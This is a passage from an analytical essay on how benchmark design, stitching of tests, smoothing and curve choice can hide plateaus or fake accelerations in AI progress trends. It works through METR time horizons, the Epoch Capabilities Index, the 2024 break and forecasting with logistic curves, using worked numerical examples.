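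*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes the reverse order, estimating each task's difficulty from AI results and then calibrating that scale to human times. Researchers could then estimate the length of tasks that nobody has timed. But the distances between tasks would again depend on an assumed link function, the weakness of the ECI that METR meant to avoid by timing people.

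## False smoothness and hidden plateaus

METR's time horizons and the ECI both give trend lines that run nearly straight for years. Models may have improved steadily, but the choice of tests and the way analysts plot the results can also straighten a trend line. The same choices can make progress appear to plateau while models are still improving.

### How the spacing of tests shapes an average

The simplest stitched series is an average of raw scores. In the running example, test A has a difficulty of 1 and test B has a difficulty of 4. The table shows their average score, and the average if test B had a difficulty of 3.

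| Year | Average, difficulties 1 and 4 | Gain in points | Average, difficulties 1 and 3 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | – | 6% | – |
| 1 | 25% | 19 | 26% | 20 |
| 2 | 45% | 20 | 50% | 24 |
| 3 | 55% | 10 | 74% | 24 |
| 4 | 75% | 20 | 94% | 20 |
| 5 | 94% | 19 | 99% | 5 |

When test A has a difficulty of 1 and test B has a difficulty of 4, progress seems to halve in the third year and then recover, because test A is near its ceiling by then and test B is still near its floor. If test B's difficulty is 3 instead, the same models produce a line that is almost straight until year 4.

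The effect fades as tests get closer together. In a long series of evenly spaced tests with a slope of 2, the total score rises fastest when the frontier matches the difficulty of a test and slowest when it is midway between two. If the tests are three units apart, the fastest rate is 2.8 times the slowest. At two units apart, it is 1.3 times the slowest, and at one unit, the two rates differ by less than 1%.

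When the tests are close together, the total score rises at a rate of roughly

(tests per unit of difficulty) × (units of ability gained per year)

So a straight line shows only that this product stayed constant. Progress could have slowed while the tests became more densely packed.

### A stall that nobody sees

Widely spaced tests can also hide a real stall. Suppose ability rises from 2.25 to 2.75 over six months, which raises the expected score from 92% to 97% on test A and from 3% to 8% on test B. With 100 questions per test, each gain of about 5 points is only 1.5 standard errors. Combining the tests raises this to 2.1 standard errors, but a conventional significance test would still miss the gain nearly half the time. An analyst with these two tests therefore cannot reliably tell six months of normal progress from six months of none.

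The same half-unit increase in ability is easy to detect when it is centred on a test's difficulty. Between abilities 0.75 and 1.25, the score on test A rises from 38% to 62%. This 24-point gain is about 3.6 standard errors, and a significance test would miss it about one time in 20.

Knowing about the false plateau doesn't help here, and may even lead the analyst to dismiss a real stall between two tests as an artifact. The middle test from section 5, with a difficulty of 2.5, would show whether progress had actually stalled.

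### Records, well-aimed tests and smoothing

Many charts plot a running maximum, the best score to date. Krakauer fitted his growth curves to such a series and reports that frontier scores rose monotonically on every major benchmark. A running maximum can't fall, so that result is little evidence that progress was steady.

The record can also rise when models haven't improved, because record scores tend to be lucky ones (section 5). If test A has 100 questions and eight successive models all have the ability of the year 2 model, luck alone adds about three months of false progress to the record.

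Joining the record points with straight lines also hides stalls. If one record comes in year 1 at ability 1 and the next in year 3 at ability 3, the chart shows a steady climb of one unit a year, although the frontier stayed at ability 1 until the second release.

The timing of new tests can straighten the line too. Krakauer notes that designers know what current models can do when they create a benchmark. Suppose they release one test a year, always at the difficulty where the best current model scores 50%, and that every model eventually takes every test. In this example, the frontier's progress halves after year 4:

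| Year | Frontier ability | Gain in ability | Gain in total score, in full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A permanent halving of the pace shows up only as a wobble around year 4. Once progress slows, each new test is only half a unit harder than the last, so the frontier still passes one test a year. (A complete halt would show, because all the new tests would then have the same difficulty and the total would stop rising.)

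Smoothing over time is the most direct source of false smoothness. Suppose ability is 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 in years 0 to 5, with no progress between years 2 and 3. A three-year moving average gives 1, 1.67, 2.33 and 3 for years 1 to 4, which is a straight line.

Regularization can do the same thing less visibly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* builds one of its curves from several polynomial pieces and assumes beforehand that each coefficient is close to the one before it. This guards against overfitting, but it also pulls a sudden stall toward the trend on either side. The ECI's penalty doesn't smooth over time, because the fit doesn't use release dates.

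Even without a penalty, the assumed shape of a curve can smooth the result. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with log human time, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it stays nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes (section 7). Replacing the straight line with a flexible curve substantially changed the 50% horizons of six AI systems in the 2-to-15-minute range and moved some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the two methods give nearly the same horizons.

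### Whether gains have moved toward harder tasks

A single line can also combine a plateau on easy tasks with rapid gains on hard ones. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI progress is spread evenly across levels of task difficulty. They grouped the tasks in METR's original data by how long they take humans, then measured how fast success rates rose before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

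For comparison, they fitted the one-parameter Rasch model (section 1), in which a single ability per AI model leaves no room for a special gain on hard tasks. The figures are percentage points a year:

| Human time | Before September 2024 | After | After, predicted by the Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
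| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest gains moved from tasks of 1 to 4 minutes to tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, as the Rasch model predicts. Success rates change fastest near 50%, and as ability rises, that point moves to harder tasks. The shift therefore need not reflect a change in what models are good at. The plateau on the shortest tasks is mostly a ceiling effect.

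According to Meng and colleagues, the only feature the Rasch model does not fully explain is the improvement on the longest tasks, where success rose 8 points a year faster than predicted. But their figures show a larger error on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, where gains were 14 points a year slower than predicted. A single rising ability therefore explains the general pattern better than it explains the rate of improvement at each task length.

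METR's data can't show whether the extra gain on long tasks came from the models, because newer models usually ran with newer harnesses. Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems that models answer without a harness. They used results for 66 models on 1,055 problems already labeled easy, medium or hard based on human contests.

They estimated each model's ability θ from the easy and medium problems alone. Holding θ fixed, they then fitted the hard problems with

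logit(p) = αθ + c + δ · post

where c is a separate constant for each problem, and post is 1 for models released after the September 2024 breakpoint and 0 for earlier ones. The number δ is the extra gain on hard problems, beyond what a model's ability predicts. The number α sets how strongly success on hard problems responds to ability, compared with the other problems. The data can hardly distinguish a high α from a high δ, so the researchers fixed α at several values:

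| Assumed α | Extra gain δ, in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.15 to 1.58 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.67 |

Their headline figure is the most conservative of these, 0.40 logits, which raises a success rate of 18% to about 25%. In the running example, that is less than two and a half months of progress. The extra gain would disappear only if α were above about 1.22, and their best estimate of α is 0.83.

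The result depends more on which models are in the sample. Without OpenAI's models, the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15 logits (both before a small correction for bias). When the researchers resampled whole companies instead of problems, the interval included zero, though eleven companies are too few for a precise answer.

A misjudged ceiling could also exaggerate the gain. If some easy problems are faulty, strong models look weaker than they are, and their results on hard problems look surprisingly good. Estimating ability from the easy problems alone gives an extra gain of 0.72 logits, compared with 0.32 from the medium problems alone, which is consistent with such faults. But the gain remains positive when estimated from the medium problems, where the ceiling matters less.

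The S-curve explains most of the apparent shift toward hard tasks, though a small real shift probably remains, at least in competitive programming. Meng and colleagues recommend publishing results by difficulty alongside any single trend line.

Scores in different subjects can also diverge. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward. Four models are far too few to establish a change, but if it is real, an average could rise steadily while scores in one subject stay flat.

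### Chains of S-curves in technology

The idea that a smooth long trend contains many S-curves is much older than AI benchmarks. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, credits Alfred Lotka with observing in 1925 that new products spread along S-curves. It also cites 1994 work in which Modis breaks one large S-curve into a cascade of smaller ones.

Computer chips are a good example. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied transistors per unit of area on Intel processors from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. A tenfold rise every nine years averages out to a doubling every 2.7 years. A straight line on a logarithmic chart would show only that average, hiding the plateaus and the faster growth between them, when density doubled about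 every 1.8 years.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a model called Step And Wait as an alternative to smooth laws such as Moore's. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, but that the S-shape doesn't hold up over longer periods. The two views are compatible, because a regular chain of S-curves averages out to an exponential. The difference still matters to a forecaster, who might be at the start of a three-year plateau.

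The long-run rates in that paper are based only on record-breaking results. A period without a new record appears as a gap between points, and a fitted line runs straight across it.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* applies the idea of a chain to METR's data. Its formula for the time horizon h of a reasoning model is

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

where b and r are S-curves in the model's release date, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their contributions. The fit puts the steepest point of the first curve in November 2024 and of the second in June 2026. In this account, reasoning took over just as the older source of progress was fading, so the total kept rising.

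The evidence for this is thin. The formula has more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential, and the paper compares them on the same data it used for fitting. It presents the chain as a plausible alternative and not as a forecast. (Section 10 discusses the final leveling-off that it implies.)

These S-curves are in the technology, whereas those in section 1 come from the measuring instrument. A plateau in a benchmark score can be a ceiling effect, but a plateau in transistor density can't, because density has no maximum score.

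The dates and scores at which tests flatten help show whether the technology has stalled or the tests have only saturated. If the technology stalls, every test should flatten at the same time, including those on which models score around 50%. If the tests are only saturating, they flatten at different times but at similar scores near their ceilings, while harder tests keep rising. Between years 2 and 3 of the running example, tests A and B gain 10 points each, but the middle test rises from 27% to 73%, so the technology has not stalled.

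### Residuals and single-test plots

A close fit to a straight line does not rule out any of these problems. The average of tests A and B has an R² of 0.99 against time, even though its gain halves in the third year. The series with a real stall (0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4) still has an R² of 0.97. METR's exponential trend has an R² of 0.98, which alone can't rule out a pause of some months.

Residuals, the gaps between the points and the fitted line, show that the line fits poorly but not always why. For the average of A and B, they are −1.2, 0.8, 3.5, −3.5, −0.8 and 1.2 points. The residuals for the series with the real stall have the same signs in the same order, so an analyst has to plot the tests separately to distinguish the two cases.

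| Cause | Residuals from the trend line | Separate plots |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, widely spaced tests | A wave that repeats with each gap between tests | One test flattens near its ceiling while the next is still near its floor |
| A real stall | A similar wave | All tests flatten at once, even at middling scores |
| A running maximum during a stall | Most later models fall below the line | The average of new models stays flat while the record creeps up |
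| Slower progress, tests aimed at the frontier | A brief wobble | Scores on newer tests take longer to climb |
| Smoothing over time | Unsmoothed points lie above the line before the stall and below it after | The original scores show the flat stretch |

For tests aimed at the frontier, the clearest sign of a slowdown is that scores take longer to climb. In the running example, if progress slows to half its pace, a score takes 4.4 years to rise from 10% to 90% instead of 2.2.

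The same approach works for time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI system's observed success rates at different task lengths against the fitted curves, and the poor fit was concentrated in systems from the GPT-4 era. They also plotted the chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against release date. With their flexible curve, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, which shows that the 15-minute tasks required little extra ability. The straight-line fit can't show this because it fixes the distance between the lines in advance.

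## Apparent acceleration and the case of 2024

Joining tests can also make steady progress appear to speed up. The main real example is from 2024, when several long-run series of AI ability began rising faster, at up to twice their earlier rate. Epoch AI attributes most of the change to the models, while Lewis suspects that new tests produced at least part of it.

### How a steeper test speeds up the line

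Suppose test B in the running example has a slope of 3, but the analyst assumes it has the same slope as test A, which is 2. Each unit of ability then adds 3 logits on test B, and the analyst counts them as 1.5 units:

apparent gain = true gain × (true slope ÷ assumed slope)

In this table, the analyst uses test A up to year 3 and then continues with test B, matching the levels in year 3.

| Year | True ability | Score | Apparent ability | Apparent gain |
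|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% on A | 0 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 50% on A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 88% on A | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 98% on A, 5% on B | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 50% on B | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 95% on B | 6 | 1.5 |

The line bends upward at the join and stays steeper, even though the models improve by one unit every year. If each later test were again 1.5 times as steep as the one before, and the analyst kept assuming a slope of 2, the apparent rate would rise to 2.25 and then to 3.4 units a year, making steady progress look exponential.

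A joint fit like the ECI's reduces this problem by estimating a slope for each test. If the estimate for test B is 3, the 3 logits count as one unit again. But the estimate depends on bridge models. Suppose the models from years 3 and 4 also take the middle test from section 5, which has a difficulty of 2.5 and a known slope of 2. They differ by 2 logits on that test, so they are one unit apart. They differ by 3 logits on test B, so its estimated slope is 3. With 100 questions per test, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.9. An estimate one standard error too low would make steady progress look 1.4 times as fast after the join, and an estimate one standard error too high would make it look about a quarter slower.

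Scores from later models tested only on B don't help show how fast the models are improving, however many there are, because fast improvement on a test with a gentle S-curve produces the same scores as slow improvement on a test with a steep one.

Regularization biases the estimated slopes toward zero, and the bias is probably largest for the newest tests, which have the least data (section 6).

Even with perfect slopes, a problem remains if the new test measures a different skill. Suppose recall and reasoning both improve by one unit a year until year 3, after which reasoning improves by two. An index that switches from recall tests to reasoning tests around year 3 will show the pace of improvement doubling. One that keeps testing recall will show a constant pace, and one that weights the two skills equally throughout will show the pace rising from 1 to 1.5 units a year. The acceleration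 in reasoning is real, but the choice of tests determines how much of it appears in the index.

If reasoning had always improved twice as fast as recall, the bridge models' scores would have reflected this too. The fit would then have given the reasoning test twice the slope, which would have removed the difference in speed. So a high fitted slope can mean either that a test's questions are close together in difficulty or that the test measures a fast-improving skill.

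### Estimates of the 2024 break

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimated abilities and letting the program choose the date. Epoch AI has since repeated the exercise with newer data. These are the main estimates:

| Series | Date of break | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone abilities, data from 2023 | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
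| The same, with older data added | Mid-2024 | – | – | About 1.7 |
| ECI | April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| METR time horizons, as first published | 2024 | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | 1.75 |
| METR time horizons, later analysis | October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |

The first two rows come from Ho and colleagues, who date the main break to April in their text and to March in a figure caption. The fourth row is their reading of the original METR paper. The ECI rates come from Epoch AI, which extended the index back to December 2021 for this purpose and warns that values before 2023 are highly uncertain. Epoch AI also supplies the later METR figure and treats the two series as consistent.

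Both series show progress speeding up in 2024, but they differ on when and by how much. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon is roughly linear in estimated ability, with an R² of 0.85. If the relationship were exact, both series would speed up by the same ratio on the same date. The latest estimates are instead a 90% speedup in April for one series and a 40% speedup in October for the other.

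According to Ho and colleagues, a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year. They chose that date because reasoning models arrived then, which makes it close to the worst case for such a forecast. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

### How often the detector gives a false alarm

A program that looks for a bend in any noisy series will find one, so Ho and colleagues tested their detector on simulated data where they knew the true trend. In their example settings, 600 models and 30 benchmarks appear between 2020 and 2030, and each model is scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Ability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and then rises faster, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the same pace as before. The detector estimates the abilities from the scores, fits a line with one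 bend, and reports an acceleration if the second slope exceeds the first by a chosen ratio.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when the noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. It was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time, and a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

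That last result is odd, since a larger change should be easier to detect. This may be partly because the detector often reports an acceleration when there is none. In simulations with steady progress, it gave false alarms 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Some of the quick detections may therefore have been correct by chance.

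An alarm from this detector is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Suppose an analyst initially considers an acceleration as likely as not, and the detector never misses a real one. After an alarm, the probability of a real acceleration is 72% if the false-alarm rate is 38%, 88% if the rate is 14%, and 65% if the rate is 54%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to flag cases for further study.

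The detector did not flag 2024, because the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the threshold of 2. That small gap matters less than a limitation of the simulation, which gave the benchmarks' difficulties a trend over time but, as described, gave their slopes no trend. The false-alarm rate therefore accounts for random noise but not for steady progress measured on increasingly steep benchmarks.

### Eight curves and four ways of preparing the data

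Epoch AI's report of April 2026 used a more careful method. Its researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures of ability and compared how well the curves predicted later results. With y for ability and t for time, the curves were:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
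| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a bend | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The extra growth multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
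| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Ability becomes infinite at time t₀ |

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the WeirdML V2 index from section 4. Because the time horizon was already in logarithms, an exponential curve on that measure means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

To compare the curves, the researchers used expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, such as June 2024 for the ECI, and measured its errors on the later data. Then they added one more observation, refitted and repeated the process. They decided beforehand that the main criterion would be errors over the next six months. Cross-validation is a stricter test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve that only fits the noise will predict later data badly.

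How often developers release models can also affect the apparent pace, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways:

- only the models that set a record on release;
- only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind;
- the best ability available on each day, held flat between records;
- daily values on straight lines drawn from one record to the next.

Suppose the best possible model improves by one unit a year. If developers release a model once a year, the daily record is on average half a unit behind what they could have released. If they release one every month, it is only about 0.04 units behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases therefore adds nearly half a unit of apparent progress, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. Straight lines between the records remove this effect, because both sets of releases lie on the same line. (The price is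 that they can hide a stall, as section 8 explained.)

Epoch AI's broad conclusions held for all four versions. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Across the other three, the reasoning split predicted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remained uncertain.

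The researchers tested the rankings by dropping single observations, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and checking whether a different curve then ranked first. They call this an approximate technique, not a formal test. The separate line for reasoning models also has the benefit of hindsight, because the researchers proposed it after they knew when those models had appeared and that they had done well.

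The three measures that sped up are not independent either. The mathematics index draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and the mock AIME competition, all of which are also in the ECI. All three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, which are well suited to reinforcement learning, where models are trained by rewarding successful attempts, because software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other subjects.

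WeirdML is hard to interpret. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on the test's restrictive conditions (section 4). The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change of pace.

### Reasoning tests for reasoning models

Lewis offers a different explanation for the ECI's break. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models should do best. The index may therefore have become more weighted toward these areas just as reasoning models were released.

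He found that, in the ECI's own fit, benchmarks released from 2024 onward are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep without regularization. He also thinks the other measures fit his account. WeirdML is a single test with a fairly gentle slope, and it shows no acceleration. In the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30 to 40% lower than those of the others. The bend in that index looks smaller to him than the one in the ECI, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

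The fit has already estimated those steeper slopes and allowed for them, so the ratio of 1.5 does not mean that the index exaggerates recent progress by half. The index would show a false acceleration only if the estimated slopes were too low for the new tests or too high for the old ones.

The two ratios give a rough idea of how large that error could be. If the new tests are really twice as steep as the old ones but the fit treats them as 1.5 times as steep, recent progress looks a third too fast relative to earlier progress. Correcting for this would reduce a 90% acceleration to about 43%. The calculation is crude, because slopes estimated without regularization can be too high when data are scarce, and turning regularization off also changes the estimated abilities. Lewis thinks regularization is probably too mild to matter much.

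The notes to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* list further weaknesses. The dividing line at 2024 is arbitrary, the averages ignore how often each benchmark is used, and Lewis had to look up some release dates himself. Newer benchmarks might really be steeper, in which case the fit would handle them correctly. Or older benchmarks might only look less steep because most of the scores come from recent models, which are near the ceiling on easy tests. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, but it does show that the benchmarks changed over the period in which the trend line bent.

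The skill-shift version of his argument is harder to dismiss, because better slope estimates would not answer it. If reasoning began to improve faster and other skills did not, the index would correctly record faster progress on its tests, but this would not show that general ability had accelerated by the same amount.

### METR's change from seconds to minutes

METR's time horizons would support the ECI's break if the two series had independent sources of error, but Lewis doubts that they do. METR's shortest tasks come from SWAA and most of the longer ones from HCAST, so its series also moves from simple tests to tests with many steps. When Lewis plots raw scores on the whole suite against time, progress speeds up after models pass about 25%, roughly where the SWAA tasks run out.

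He expects HCAST to have a steeper slope because each of its tasks resembles a chain of short actions that must all succeed, just as every token of an exact-match answer must be correct. In section 3's example, scores on hundred-token answers rose from 10% to 90% about 1.4 times as fast as scores on single tokens.

That would be about enough to explain a 40% acceleration if scores translated directly into horizons, but they don't. A horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, and a curve can become steeper without moving that point. At a constant rate of progress, horizons would grow faster only if each doubling of task length required less extra ability among HCAST tasks than among SWAA tasks.

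Nguyen and Fithian did find such a stretch between 2 and 30 minutes (section 7), but it seems to be in the wrong place to explain the break. Frontier models passed through most of it between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of an hour. Horizons were therefore growing too easily for much of the time before the break, which should have made the later acceleration harder to see.

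Mixing gentle and steep tasks distorts the fitted curves. Lewis uses this distortion to explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 when METR counts all tasks under 15 minutes as passes. A single curve is fitted to both groups, and removing the failures on short tasks lets it follow the steeper group. But the effect on the trend is modest. Claude Sonnet 3.7's horizon is one hour, so reaching 12 hours takes 3.6 doublings and reaching 9 takes 3.2. Even if the older model's horizon needed no correction, the growth rate would fall by only about 12%, while undoing a 40% acceleration would require a fall of 29%.

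The dates also count against Lewis's explanation. GPT-4 already succeeded on 98% of SWAA tasks (section 7), so the frontier had left the SWAA range by March 2023, 18 months before the break that Epoch AI found in METR's series. The date of the break is uncertain because few frontier models came out in those years, but an error of 18 months would be large.

### Whether reasoning models explain the date

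The timing is also a problem for the usual explanation, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI.

The way the bent line is fitted can explain the gap. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Suppose September 2024 also brought a one-off jump, as in the reasoning split. If the two pieces of the fitted line have to meet, the line must bend early to reach the higher level. Lines that rise by 6 and 14 points a year cross five months before a jump of 3.3 points, so a jump of that size in September would produce a bend in April, when nothing had happened. The jump would also be hard to measure, since the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0.

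However, non-reasoning models may have sped up as well. These are the best ones among the examples that Ho and colleagues list:

| Model | Released | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.09 |

They gained 0.07 units in the first year and 0.42 in the second. They averaged about 0.25 units a year, or 6 to 7 ECI points, so a single line at 6 points a year would hide the difference between the years. Five selected models are too few to establish a trend, but if the pattern is real, reasoning models cannot fully explain it. Developers may have improved their training before September 2024, or newer tests may have widened the measured gaps between all recent models, as Lewis's account would predict.

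Stretching cannot explain everything either. On the same scale, o1-mini has an ability of 2.16, while the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version released a month later has 1.97. The gap equals more than six months of progress at the pre-2024 rate. Changes in the tests over time can't explain a gap between models released so close together. A slope error could enlarge the gap but not create it, though a set of tests that favours reasoning could create it.

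Attributing the apparent acceleration to "reasoning models" is also imprecise. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within a few months of one another. They used more computing power when running the models, made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. Release dates alone aren't enough to separate the effects of these changes.

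Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, accepts that the acceleration may be real but suggests it is temporary. Developers may be scaling up expensive new methods from a very small base, which gives fast gains until the methods reach full scale. Popst also argues that AI's help with research did not cause the acceleration, because the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools helped researchers.

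### Checks that could separate the explanations

The slope error, the shift toward reasoning and a general acceleration predict different results if someone changes the set of tests:

| Check | Errors in slopes | Tests shifted toward reasoning | General acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only tests with mid-range scores both before and after spring 2024 | Break shrinks or disappears | Break remains on reasoning tests | Break remains on all tests |
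| Fit reasoning tests and other tests separately | Break follows the slope errors, not the subject | Break appears only on reasoning tests | Break appears on both |
| Score each model only on tests older than the model | Break shrinks | Break shrinks | Break remains |
| Fit METR's HCAST tasks alone | Break shrinks if the change from SWAA caused it | Same | Break remains |

A reader of Lewis's essay proposed the third check, and Lewis suggested versions of the first two. He expects that restricting the ECI to older tests would weaken the acceleration only mildly. He adds that if the break vanished under a different link function, that would be much stronger evidence than if it remained.

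All four checks discard data, which makes a break harder to detect even if it is real. For this reason, Lewis did not refit the index on subsets of benchmarks. If a break disappears under one of these checks, that should count against a real acceleration only if the break usually still appears in random subsets of the same size.

Simulation avoids this problem. Researchers could rerun Ho and colleagues' trial with steady growth in ability and new tests that are 1.5 or 2 times as steep as the old ones. The share of runs with an apparent acceleration of 90% or more would show whether slope errors could plausibly explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. For the real data, running older models on newer tests would help by adding the bridge models needed to estimate the slopes.

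If the shift toward reasoning explained the break, the remaining disagreement would be about what the index should measure. Lewis accepts that the most important abilities may depend more on reasoning as models improve, so a tilt toward reasoning tests could be appropriate. An index that tracks usefulness can change its mix of tests for that reason, but comparing the pace before and after 2024 requires the same mix throughout.

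## Extrapolating a joined series

A small bend in a fitted line has little effect within the range of the data, but it can shift a forecast by years. Joining tests adds to the difficulty of forecasting, but much of that difficulty is already present with a single test.

### Two scores and five forecasts

Suppose the best model's score on a test rises from 20% to 50% in a year. Extending that gain for two more years gives different answers on the scales from section 2:

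| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2, forecast | Year 3, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 20% | 50% | 80% | 110% |
| Log score | 20% | 50% | 125% | 313% |
| Log error rate | 20% | 50% | 69% | 80% |
| Logit | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
| Probit | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |

On the raw scale, the model gains 30 points a year and passes 100% in year 3. On the logit scale, the odds of a right answer quadruple every year, from 1:4 to 1:1, 4:1 and 16:1. The raw scale, the logit and the probit all predict 80% for year 2, so a score of 80% that year wouldn't show which to trust.

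Two scores are a weak basis for a forecast, even on the right scale. If the test has 100 questions, the 95% range for the year 3 logit forecast runs from about 78% to 99% from sampling error alone.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026), a blog post, criticises charts that fit exponential curves to percentages. One such chart covers GDPval, a test that compares models' work with that of human experts. The chart's curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April. The post is right that such a curve can't continue, but its conclusion that the models' improvement is slowing doesn't follow, because a steady rise in ability also produces a flattening score (section 1).

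None of these forecasts predicts ability beyond the test. In the running example, extending test A's logits to year 6 gives a score of 99.995%. The same model would score 98% on test B, which has a difficulty of 4, but only 0.03% on a test with a difficulty of 10. Test A's scores would be the same whichever harder test came next, so a forecaster needs bridge models to know how much harder that test is.

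### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

If the ceiling is unknown, a forecaster might try to estimate it from the curve. A logistic curve over time has the form

score = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint, the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling. Here are two such curves with a growth rate of 1, and an exponential with no ceiling:

| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint 4 | Ceiling 50, midpoint 3.31 | No ceiling |
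|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 27 | 21 | 37 |
| 4 | 50 | 33 | 100 |
| 6 | 88 | 47 | 739 |

Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is close to K · e^(−rm) · e^(rt). Early data therefore determine the product K · e^(−rm) but not K itself. Halving the ceiling and moving the midpoint earlier by (ln 2)/r, which is 0.69 years when r is 1 per year, leaves the product unchanged.

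If these numbers were percentages on a test, the two logistic curves would differ by 1.3 points in year 2. An evaluator would need about 2,400 questions to make that gap twice the standard error of a score. By year 4 the gap is 17 points and easy to see, but the lower curve has already passed its midpoint, so the evaluator can tell where the ceiling is only after growth has begun to slow.

The same problem arises if growth speeds up. Suppose the first doubling of a quantity takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the quantity would become infinite at that point. Five doublings take about 16 months on this path and 20 months at a constant rate, a small difference if the measurements are noisy.

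### The dispute over METR's trend

Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no known upper limit. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data do not support exponential growth, even over short periods. Their paper, which proposed the chain of S-curves described in section 8, later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons then available and found that its inflection point, where growth in hours stops speeding up, had already passed.

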